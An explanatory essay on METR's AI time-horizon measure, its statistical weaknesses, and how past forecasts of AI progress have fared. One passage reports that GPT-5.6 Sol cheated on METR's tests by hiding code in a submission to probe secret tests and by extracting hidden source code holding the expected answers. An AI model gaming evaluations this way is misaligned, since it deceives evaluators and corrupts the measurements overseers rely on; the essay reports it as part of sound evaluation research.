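Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives most of the estimates in this table.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
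| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, which is 7.5 doublings, or one every 4.7 months. METR's own doubling times depend on the starting date. In January 2026 it re-estimated them as 196 days for the whole series (close to the earlier estimate of 207), 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. After another year at these rates, a 12-hour horizon would reach 44, 83 or 206 hours, respectively.

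METR calculated those doubling times before March 2026, when it corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure. One term had made all the curves slightly too flat, and removing it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% drop is about a third of a doubling, so the correction would lengthen even the 89-day figure by only a few days.

The newest estimates are much less certain than the older ones. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving METR few failures from which to estimate an upper limit. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy." The problem was worse for Mythos Preview. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

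In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in an intermediate submission to get information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The Decoder reports that the model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, a difference of over four and a half doublings, depending on how METR treated such attempts. METR considered none of the values reliable.

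### Did the choice of tasks produce the exponential?

*How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post by shash42 on the forum LessWrong, criticised the chart. Nearly all the leading models' progress that year was at horizons between one and four hours, a range that included only 14 tasks. METR had published descriptions of the tasks, and most were cybersecurity puzzles and machine learning problems, which AI companies have their own reasons to train for. A company could therefore lengthen its model's measured horizon considerably, even by accident, without making the model better at long tasks in general.

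With so few tasks, one cluster of failures also has a large effect on the measured horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours, but its horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks that take between two and four hours.

The post also argued that the exponential trend was almost automatic. When shash42 ignored which tasks each model had passed and calculated its horizon from only its overall percentage of tasks passed and a fixed slope, the horizons still formed a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

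This works because METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. From one second to 30 hours is a factor of 108,000, or about 17 doublings. If the tasks are evenly spread over that range, each doubling of the horizon adds about 6% of them to the ones a model can do. With s as the fraction of tasks passed,

h ≈ 1 second × 2^(17s)

The horizon then grows exponentially if the score rises by the same number of points each year. Doubling every 207 days requires a rise of only 10 or 11 percentage points a year. One commenter pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 5 points higher than GPT-5 (75% versus 70%), yet its horizon was about twice as long.

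A METR employee replied that the horizons still grew exponentially when a straight line replaced the logistic curve, so the curve did not cause the trend. The employee gave other reasons for it: the tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, raw scores have risen at a steady rate, and models consistently find longer tasks harder.

The spread of the tasks explains why the raw score rises in a straight line, but it doesn't create the exponential growth in hours. Suppose METR had used 30 tasks that take one hour, two hours and so on up to 30. Successive models with horizons of one, two, four and eight hours would have passed about one, two, four and eight tasks, so the raw score would have grown exponentially too. The fitting procedure also doesn't use the models' release dates, so if models had stopped passing additional tasks for a year, the horizon would have stopped growing as well.

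The objection about the 14 tasks is stronger. A commenter who helped write METR's original paper agreed that the small number and narrow range of tasks were among the paper's main limitations.

### Does doubling the hours double the ability?

Even if the horizon in hours is growing exponentially, ability may not be. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that nobody has a scale for measuring how fast ability grows. Comparing the sizes of two improvements requires an *interval scale*, on which equal differences in the number mean equal differences in the thing measured, as with degrees Celsius for temperature. Measuring growth by a constant factor also requires a true zero, which Celsius lacks and Kelvin has. Test scores don't provide either for ability. Someone who answers six of ten maths questions is probably better at maths than someone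 who answers four, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better.

Hours have a true zero, but Lewis suggests that they are related to ability exponentially, with the time a person needs for a task growing by a constant factor with each step in difficulty. An adult can recall 7 × 8 in a second but might need weeks with textbooks to answer one question from a doctoral exam in mathematics. Few people would say that a mathematician's ability exceeds a child's by the ratio of those two times. If Lewis is right, the logarithm of the horizon is a better measure of ability than the horizon itself, and exponential growth in hours means roughly steady growth in ability. Psychologists often use a similar model to study how long people take to answer test questions.

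How long a task takes also depends on who does it. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than its hired testers at tasks taken from METR's code. Timing more skilled people would shorten all the horizons but would probably leave the doubling time about the same.

Lewis's best example compares two successive versions of one model. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes. If ability is proportional to time horizon, Opus 4.6 gained 426 minutes over Opus 4.5, which is more than all the progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis concedes that Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend and that its confidence interval is very wide. But anything that doubles every seven months gains as much in each seven months as in all its previous history. The number of people infected with a virus can easily grow this way, but it is hard to believe that ability does.

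METR staff had partly anticipated this in their replies on LessWrong. One thought complexity and time would naturally have an exponential relationship, because each task is made up of several simpler ones. Buying groceries, for instance, consists of driving to the shop, shopping and driving back. The same person didn't expect an assistant with twice the horizon to seem twice as good. Its user would have to step in half as often, but each problem would take longer to sort out, so the work might go only about 1.2 times faster. That figure is a guess, but it suggests that METR's staff and Lewis disagree less about the chart than many of the people who share it do.

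### Why the Epoch Capabilities Index looks linear

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a much calmer picture. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, in a roughly straight line. To combine benchmarks, the index assumes that each model's score on each one follows

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker from stronger models. This is the same formula as METR's, with C in place of the logarithm of the horizon and D in place of the logarithm of the task's length. A steady rise in the index and exponential growth in the horizon can therefore describe the same progress. If the horizon doubled every 131 days while the index rose by 14 points a year, each doubling corresponded to about 5 points.

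That doesn't make the index the truer measure. Its zero and unit size are arbitrary, but this is harmless, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150 because Epoch AI changed the scale. The assumed curve matters more, because it determines which gains count as equal. With α at 1, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit of capability, and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. A different curve would give different intervals, and the data give little reason to prefer one curve over another. When Ho, Denain and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at both ends, it fitted about equally well.

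Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly small problem, since it would leave the overall picture much the same. He is more concerned that benchmarks change along with the models. Researchers design benchmarks to distinguish between current models. From 2024, many new benchmarks tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as developers were training models to reason. On average, these benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. If the index counts some of that extra sharpness as extra capability, progress will seem to have sped up.

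Both the index and the time horizon showed faster progress from 2024. Lewis thinks the same distortion may affect both, though many people take their agreement as confirmation. The easiest quarter of METR's tasks are almost all single-step, and the horizon began to rise faster at about the point where models had mastered them. Longer tasks probably separate models more sharply, because a model has to get many steps right in a row. Lewis calls his evidence "far from conclusive", since the benchmarks may have become sharper while the index still measured the models correctly.

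The same uncertainty affects the 1.9-fold acceleration that The Indian Express reported from METR's investigation at Anthropic, because METR measured it on the company's own version of the index. A point gained in 2026 may not represent as much improvement as one gained in 2024, and the confidence interval doesn't account for that.

### How much depends on the statistics?

In March 2026 Alexander Barry examined how much the time horizons depend on modelling choices, in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, written for METR. The logistic curve gives models almost no chance of failing a task of a few seconds, but they sometimes do fail such tasks. These failures flatten the whole fitted curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one. When Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9,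 even though its record had improved. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

A handful of tasks can matter just as much. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and without them the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the difference comes from the research problems among them. Opus 4.5 passed four of these in 0% to 50% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 passed them in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the research problems. Barry suspected the drop only reflected how few tasks there were.

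The human completion times are another source of error. Barry estimated that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the experts' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are disproportionately ones whose length METR has overestimated, which inflates the measured horizons of the strongest models. A rough correction lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, but Barry couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. Task selection remained the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

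These errors affect the long trend much less than the recent one. Suppose the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 6 hours instead of 12, and the earlier estimates were right. The horizon would then have doubled 6.5 times since GPT-4 instead of 7.5, and the average doubling time would rise from 4.7 months to 5.4. But it would have doubled only once, not twice, since GPT-5, which was released six months before Opus 4.6, so the recent doubling time would be six months instead of three. METR's data are therefore good evidence that the horizon grew exponentially and rapidly over several years, but poor evidence that the growth sped up in the winter of 2025–26.

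Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned another assumption, that each doubling of the human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They used a flexible curve f to convert human time into difficulty:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b × f(log₂ t)

Here a is the ability of a particular AI, while b and f are the same for every AI. Using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs, they found that f rises in a nearly straight line over most of its range but is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For an AI, a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult than one that takes two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

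Their models predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's method did, mostly for AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the two approaches gave nearly the same curves. Nguyen and Fithian say they don't challenge the exponential growth in the chart, but they warn that longer tasks may include other flat or steep stretches. If there is a flat stretch beyond 30 hours, the horizon could increase sharply there even if the AIs improved little.

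They also plotted each AI's ability a directly, after converting it to the scale of METR's chart. The result was almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to those than the corrected horizons were. METR's method may therefore be measuring a general ability to pass these tasks and expressing it in hours. This is fairly good news for anyone interested in the pace of progress, because the straight line doesn't depend on the flat stretch, but less good for anyone who wants to know exactly how long a task a model can do.

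Using another sensible definition of success changes the growth rate far more than any of these corrections. METR requires 50% reliability at every task length, but people also fail long tasks. The curve for its human testers implies that they would complete about 22% of 16-hour tasks and 3% of one-month tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore measures the longest task on which a model is more reliable than those testers. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, more than three times as fast as METR's, which doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. A hyperbola also fitted it better than an exponential did. The evidence is weak, because METR thinks its testers had too little incentive to finish long tasks, and whether the hyperbola fits better depends on which models are included.

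### Do the hours matter in themselves?

The time horizon could be a useful metric even if it doesn't measure ability. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so an AI that can do eight-hour tasks might replace more paid work than one that can do only one-hour tasks. On this view, exponential growth in the horizon is important in itself, regardless of how intelligence changes.

Lewis thinks this defence helps a little. But the amount of work an AI saves depends on how often it fails and how long people spend checking its work, as well as on the length of the task. While the horizon rose from about one hour to about five, the effect of AI on software engineers' productivity in METR's studies went from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, and the later figure comes with many caveats. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad, because it is clear why they matter. A quantity with meaningful units can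 still be a poor one to extrapolate, though. A commenter replied that if the recent trend in Anthropic's revenue continued, the company's revenue would equal the rest of gross world product in about three years.

The defence also assumes that hours spent on METR's tasks can represent hours of other work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's list of ways the tasks differ from such work: a computer can score every task, no task involves other people or AI agents, few require economical use of a limited resource, and few punish mistakes. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* argues that automatic scoring biases the results in AI's favour, because developers can train models on anything a computer can check. It compares forecasting transformative AI from these tasks to forecasting a Moon landing from Stone Age canoeing records. A commenter answered that the trend was similar for METR's messier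 and tidier tasks. If that held for real work, models would reach each horizon later but improve at the same rate. However, METR has few very messy tasks, so this is weak support.

The measure works in another field only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, which isn't guaranteed. A calculator multiplies two eight-digit numbers as reliably as two single digits, so the time a person needs doesn't predict whether it will succeed. Kwa and Cheng tested the measure on other benchmarks for METR in 2025. Nguyen and Fithian report that the pair found only a low correlation between human time and AI success at understanding videos, and questioned whether a time horizon made sense there. Results in other areas were more favourable. Comments on *The “Length” of “Horizons”* describe exponential growth in several fields at different rates, with doubling times of less than ten months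 in many. METR staff add that many of the benchmarks covered too narrow a range of task lengths to provide much evidence.

Mertens and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of workers' evaluations of how well AI did tasks from the labour market. Nguyen and Fithian report that, across this broad range of work, how long a task takes a human was a poor predictor of whether AI succeeded at it. This is a more serious problem for the defence than for METR's software results. If an AI is about as likely to fail a ten-minute task as a four-hour one, an employer can learn little from a forecast in hours about which jobs it could do. AI may still be improving quickly at such work, but we would need another way to measure the improvement.

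METR has begun to test less tidy work. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used only five tasks, one of which involved reasoning about conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). Two months later, METR published its next update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks for this update and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

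Models did less well where the work called for judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer quickly, which may be why models have improved faster at coding than at this kind of work. Forecasters can't extrapolate from a score of zero, because it doesn't show whether the models were close to a useful design or years away.

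## How have extrapolations of AI trends fared so far?

Kwa and colleagues published their forecast in March 2025, so it can be checked against models released since then. Their central estimate was a one-month time horizon in mid-2029. At one doubling every 207 days, that implies about 1.4 hours in August 2025, 2 hours in November 2025 and 2.6 hours in February 2026. For the leading models of those months, METR measured horizons of about 3 hours (GPT-5), 4.9 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) and 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6). The forecast was too low by factors of about 2, 2.4 and 4.6, and Opus 4.6 reached its horizon about 15 months earlier than forecast. The low end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is still twice the forecast.

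METR changed its tasks in January 2026, which may explain part of the gap. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks in the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less, so METR needed much longer ones for newer models.

Kwa and colleagues' other extrapolation, which extended only the faster pace of 2024 and 2025, has been more accurate. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the new measurements, estimates recent growth at about 10-fold a year, compared with about 3-fold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. METR's investigation at Anthropic found that progress was speeding up, which so far counts against that prediction.

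A small backtest shows what a trend line could have predicted without hindsight about the growth rate. Using the models in the previous section's table, it draws a line from GPT-4 to the newest model available at the time and extends that line to the next model's release date.

| Newest model at the time | Next model | Forecast of no change | Trend forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | GPT-5 | 40 minutes | 1.6 hours | 3 hours |
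| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 hours | 4.4 hours | 4.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 hours | 7.3 hours | 12 hours |

Extrapolating the trend was more accurate each time than assuming no change, but the forecasts were all too low, by factors of 1.9, 1.1 and 1.6. Someone who never updated the line after o1 would have predicted 3.1 hours for February 2026, too low by a factor of almost four. Three forecasts that share a starting point are a tiny sample, and the calculation uses some measurements that METR made only later.

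### Two forecasts for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published forecasts for the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the faster recent growth was real, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

After Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative. The model's estimated time horizon was 12 hours, and even the slow doubling time of 207 days would raise that to about 36 hours by the end of December. She didn't take the 12 hours literally, but Opus 4.6 had also solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Her new guess for the end of December was more than 100 hours, which would require a doubling roughly every three and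 a half months.

Cotra also suggested that the horizon might start to grow faster than exponentially. Most software projects that take months are collections of shorter tasks, so an AI that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might complete far longer projects by dividing them up. She doubted this would work completely, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

Her 24-hour forecast may never be checked precisely, because METR could no longer measure the strongest models precisely. Her forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index is easier to check. She expected the best score to rise from 154 to 169 during 2026, and by the summer it had reached 161, about halfway.

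Schrittwieser predicted that models would work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. If a 50% time horizon of eight hours counts, this came true about four months early. But a time horizon doesn't measure how long a model works, so the trend he extrapolated has held up better than his prediction about working alone.

His other prediction for 2026 was that at least one model would match human experts across many industries. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that on GDPval, the test he relied on, experts judged GPT-5.2's work at least as good as a professional's in about 71% of comparisons. That meets the prediction a year early, though OpenAI designed and ran the test. GDPval's tasks also come with complete instructions, which many real assignments lack.

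Some forecasters extrapolated too steeply. In mid-2025, jamesoofou (2025) expected that by mid-2026 AI would do programming tasks that take people 64 hours. Reaching that level from o3's 110 minutes would have required about five doublings in a year. METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 was about a fifth of the 64 hours, although the confidence interval just includes the forecast, extending to 66 hours.

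### Aschenbrenner's half an order of magnitude a year

Aschenbrenner's trend line for physical compute starts at GPT-4's roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations and rises by half an order of magnitude a year, reaching 3 × 10²⁶ in July 2025. Grok 4, released that month, used about 5 × 10²⁶, or 1.6 times as much. Most other large models were below the line. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, still in training that June, had an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ operations, about a sixth of the trend value.

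Aschenbrenner's forecasts for the industry were more accurate than his forecasts for single projects. His projections implied about $300 billion of AI investment worldwide in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone planned about $320 billion of capital spending that year, though not all of it was for AI. His projections also implied a single cluster equivalent to about 300,000 H100 chips by mid-2025, while the largest confirmed clusters had 100,000 to 150,000.

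He expected the AI revenue of a leading company to double every six months, reaching $20 billion to $40 billion by the end of 2025 and $100 billion by mid-2026. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, at the bottom of his range, and a little over $40 billion in 2026. The 2026 forecast was too high by more than a factor of two, which at his predicted growth rate is a delay of somewhat more than half a year.

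Nobody can check the other half of his count, algorithmic progress, in the same way, because estimates of it differ so much that almost any outcome would match one of them.

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) checked a wider selection of Aschenbrenner's claims against events up to May 2026. Most of those about technology and energy had come true or were on course. For example, when the best score on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, was about 60%, Aschenbrenner expected AI to answer nearly all the questions within one or two model generations. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview later scored 94%. Most of his political predictions had failed so far. He expected the US government to take over the leading laboratories by 2027 or 2028 and tighten chip export controls, but the laboratories remained private competitors and those controls loosened.

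Dubach calls the counting of orders of magnitude "unusually well calibrated". Calibration means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, which a list of hits and misses can't show. But the contrast between the hits and misses is informative, because Aschenbrenner could read compute off a chart, whereas his expectation of a government takeover depended on how politicians would respond.

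### How the AI 2027 team graded its own scenario

The scenario *AI 2027* gave many figures for specific dates. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that its timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the writing began. He also points out that adding detail makes any scenario less likely to come true as a whole.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The team calculated a pace for each of 15 numerical predictions, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. The results varied a great deal:

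- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late.
- Growth in compute was mostly on schedule, except perhaps in the largest single training run.
- The time horizon at 80% reliability grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the team's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph it had published, which contained an error.

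The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping them by subject first gives 58% to 66%, while treating all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team prefers the grouped figure because seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, while most of the team's uncertainty is about what a given amount of compute will achieve. The choice is reasonable, but the team was grading its own work. Grouping also hides some results. One of the graders told a reviewer at Second Thoughts that the 80% pace for revenue and valuation was the average of one prediction that had been too low and one that had been too high.

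The AI Futures Project's later grading, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90%. The increase may partly reflect a change in which predictions were graded. The team dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included a large error on SWE-bench Verified, and the late-2025 compute predictions, which had mostly been accurate. The team also acknowledged that China had apparently not merged its AI projects by mid-2026, as it does in the scenario, and that the largest numerical error was in how many Americans would regard AI as an important issue.

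The team also forecasts that, at 65% of the scenario's pace, the final climb from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 rather than all happening in 2027. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Both forecasts assume that the rest of the scenario is wrong only about speed. Most of its major events come after AI begins to speed up AI research, which had hardly started in 2025, so its accuracy for that year is weak evidence that the later part is right.

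The team's own dates became later over 2025, then earlier. Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. The AI Futures Project (2026) attributes this change partly to METR's revised time horizons and to newly tested models.

Kokotajlo had a good record before *AI 2027*. In 2021 he wrote a blog post describing the next five years of AI, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly everything right. Among the misses it lists, American limits on chip exports to China and AI's first victory over people at the board game Diplomacy came earlier than he expected, and AI propaganda spread less than he expected. Scott Alexander, who wrote this assessment, also helped write *AI 2027*, so it isn't independent.

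METR, Cotra, Schrittwieser and the AI 2027 team also all used the time horizon, so one unusually strong model can make several of their forecasts look better or worse at once. Nearly all the outcomes date from 2025 and 2026, when investment was growing very fast. They are good evidence that the growth in those two years was real and that extrapolating the trend predicted it better than expecting a plateau, but they can't show how well such forecasts do when investment falls.

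### Do experts do better than a trend line?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how accurately people predict events, ran a tournament with 169 experts and *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records of prediction. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have known answers so far.

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Across four questions about AI tests, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%. The same people were too optimistic about clean energy, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain their AI forecasts. Experts expected hydrogen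 made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

The institute also compared the participants with two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either. The median of many people's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't clearly beat the trend rule. This is limited support for extrapolating AI trends, because the 38 questions also covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons and energy, and many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

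In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its monthly panel of AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others to predict the best AI score on the hard problems in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a competitive programming benchmark. No model had solved any of the hard problems when the benchmark came out. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

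The problems change over time, so later models may score lower on newer sets, though the institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher. A reader also pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Fourteen per cent is about two problems, so the large error was a difference of about three problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. With so few problems, a 95% interval around GPT-5.2's result runs from about 12% to 62%.

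The panel's spring 2026 forecasts matched the trend much more closely, but they started from an outdated figure. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest time horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Extending 1.5 hours at the seven-month doubling time also gives 3.5. But on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

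The same experts gave 2030 as their median date for a horizon of eight hours at 80% reliability, while superforecasters gave 2028. From 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, the seven-month trend would reach eight hours in September 2027. The experts therefore followed the trend for a few months and then expected growth to slow. They may still be right about the slowdown, since no results so far test that part of their forecast.

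People who follow AI closely don't always overestimate its progress, even when they expect dramatic change. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, mostly young AI professionals. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | At time of forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
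| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

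The respondents forecast scores on the five tests fairly accurately. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. So accurate forecasts of test scores don't show who is right about the longer term, because people can agree on next year's scores but disagree about what they mean.

Bold predictions that were not based on a trend did worse. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of other people's forecasts, rates as mostly false Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem (one of the most famous open questions in mathematics) that year, but none did.

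### From scores to effects

The AI 2027 team predicted the growth of the time horizon almost exactly, if one uses the corrected curve, but badly overestimated how much AI was speeding up researchers. When the team wrote the scenario, METR had not yet published its trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI. The AI Futures Project later said it had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025, and that its new estimate for late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for the start of the year.

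The survey's median forecast for revenue was too low by almost half. Cotra, who came third of the 421, also guessed too low, at $17 billion, though her benchmark forecasts had mostly been too high. An outdated starting figure explains only part of the error. Epoch AI estimates that combined revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, so it grew 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents had assumed it would double or triple. Customers were clearly finding uses for AI, but revenue doesn't measure how much more they produced with it, and most executives in the survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite had seen no effect on productivity.

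Forecasters disagree about the effects of an AI capability even when they agree on the capability itself. For *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what would follow from several hypothetical results in AI research, and the respondents disagreed significantly.

It can also be hard to tell whether AI has reached a milestone. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future*, describe a dispute about when AI will match the best human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen one or two. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had reached parity on ForecastBench, the institute's own test, which seemed to prove Cowen right. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, objects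 that on many questions the systems receive the current prediction-market price, which is already a good forecast. Of the systems and people with enough results to test, 442 did worse than that price, and none convincingly beat it.

The AI 2027 team has responded to the gap by extrapolating an effect directly. Its newer method is based mainly on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The team assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling of uplift minus one every 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Uplift minus one would then take about 21 months to grow from 1 to 19.

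This puts the forecast closer to something that matters, but the starting value is much less certain than a test score. METR's study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, who may be biased upward, estimated 4. With the same doubling time, the automated coder is 33 months away if today's uplift is 1.2 and 13 months away if it is 4.

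## How can a reader test an extrapolation?

A reader can test most projections of AI progress with a pocket calculator and seven questions.

1. What exactly does the chart plot, and in what units? Operations, test points and hours of human work can all give straight lines, but they support very different claims.
2. What causes the growth, and will the cause persist? A trend ends when its cause does, however long it has lasted.
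3. Is there a known ceiling, and how near is it? A ceiling that someone can calculate from outside the data, such as the number of people a virus can infect, limits how many doublings remain.
4. How far does the projection reach compared with the record behind it? A small error in the growth rate becomes a large error in a long forecast.
5. Do other curves fit as well, and what do they predict? If two curves match the past equally well but disagree about the future, the data can't decide between them.
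6. How wide is the honest range? Published intervals often leave out the largest source of error, which is a change in the trend.
7. What links the projected number to the claim? The number can arrive on time and the claim can still be false.

### A month of work, in hours

In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues wrote that, if their results carried over to real software work, within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. The deadline is March 2030.

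The chart plots the 50% time horizon and counts a month as 167 working hours. A calendar month has about 730 hours, so using that figure by mistake would add about two doublings. The hours also reflect how long tasks take people who are new to a project. When METR tried the measure on its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the maintainers did. At that ratio, a "one-month" task would take a maintainer between 9 and 33 hours. The ratio is probably smaller for large projects, because contractors learn the code as they work.

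The growth has several causes, and some may not last. Kwa and colleagues examined samples of failed runs and found that GPT-4 had kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of 31, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. Developers can remove a fault like that only once, so later growth has to come from other improvements. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the pace will slow when reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. But AI assistance with research could raise the pace, and METR thinks it is already speeding up progress at Anthropic.

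The time horizon has no known ceiling, but in early 2026 none of METR's tasks was longer than 30 hours, so the chart could have stopped measuring progress well before models stopped improving. The projection also extends to task lengths that METR had not tested, where a flat or steep stretch of the kind Nguyen and Fithian warn about could make the projected dates earlier or later.

The projection is fairly short when measured in doublings. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which is 14 doublings in seven years. Going from 12 hours to 167 hours takes another 3.8 doublings, or log₂(167/12).

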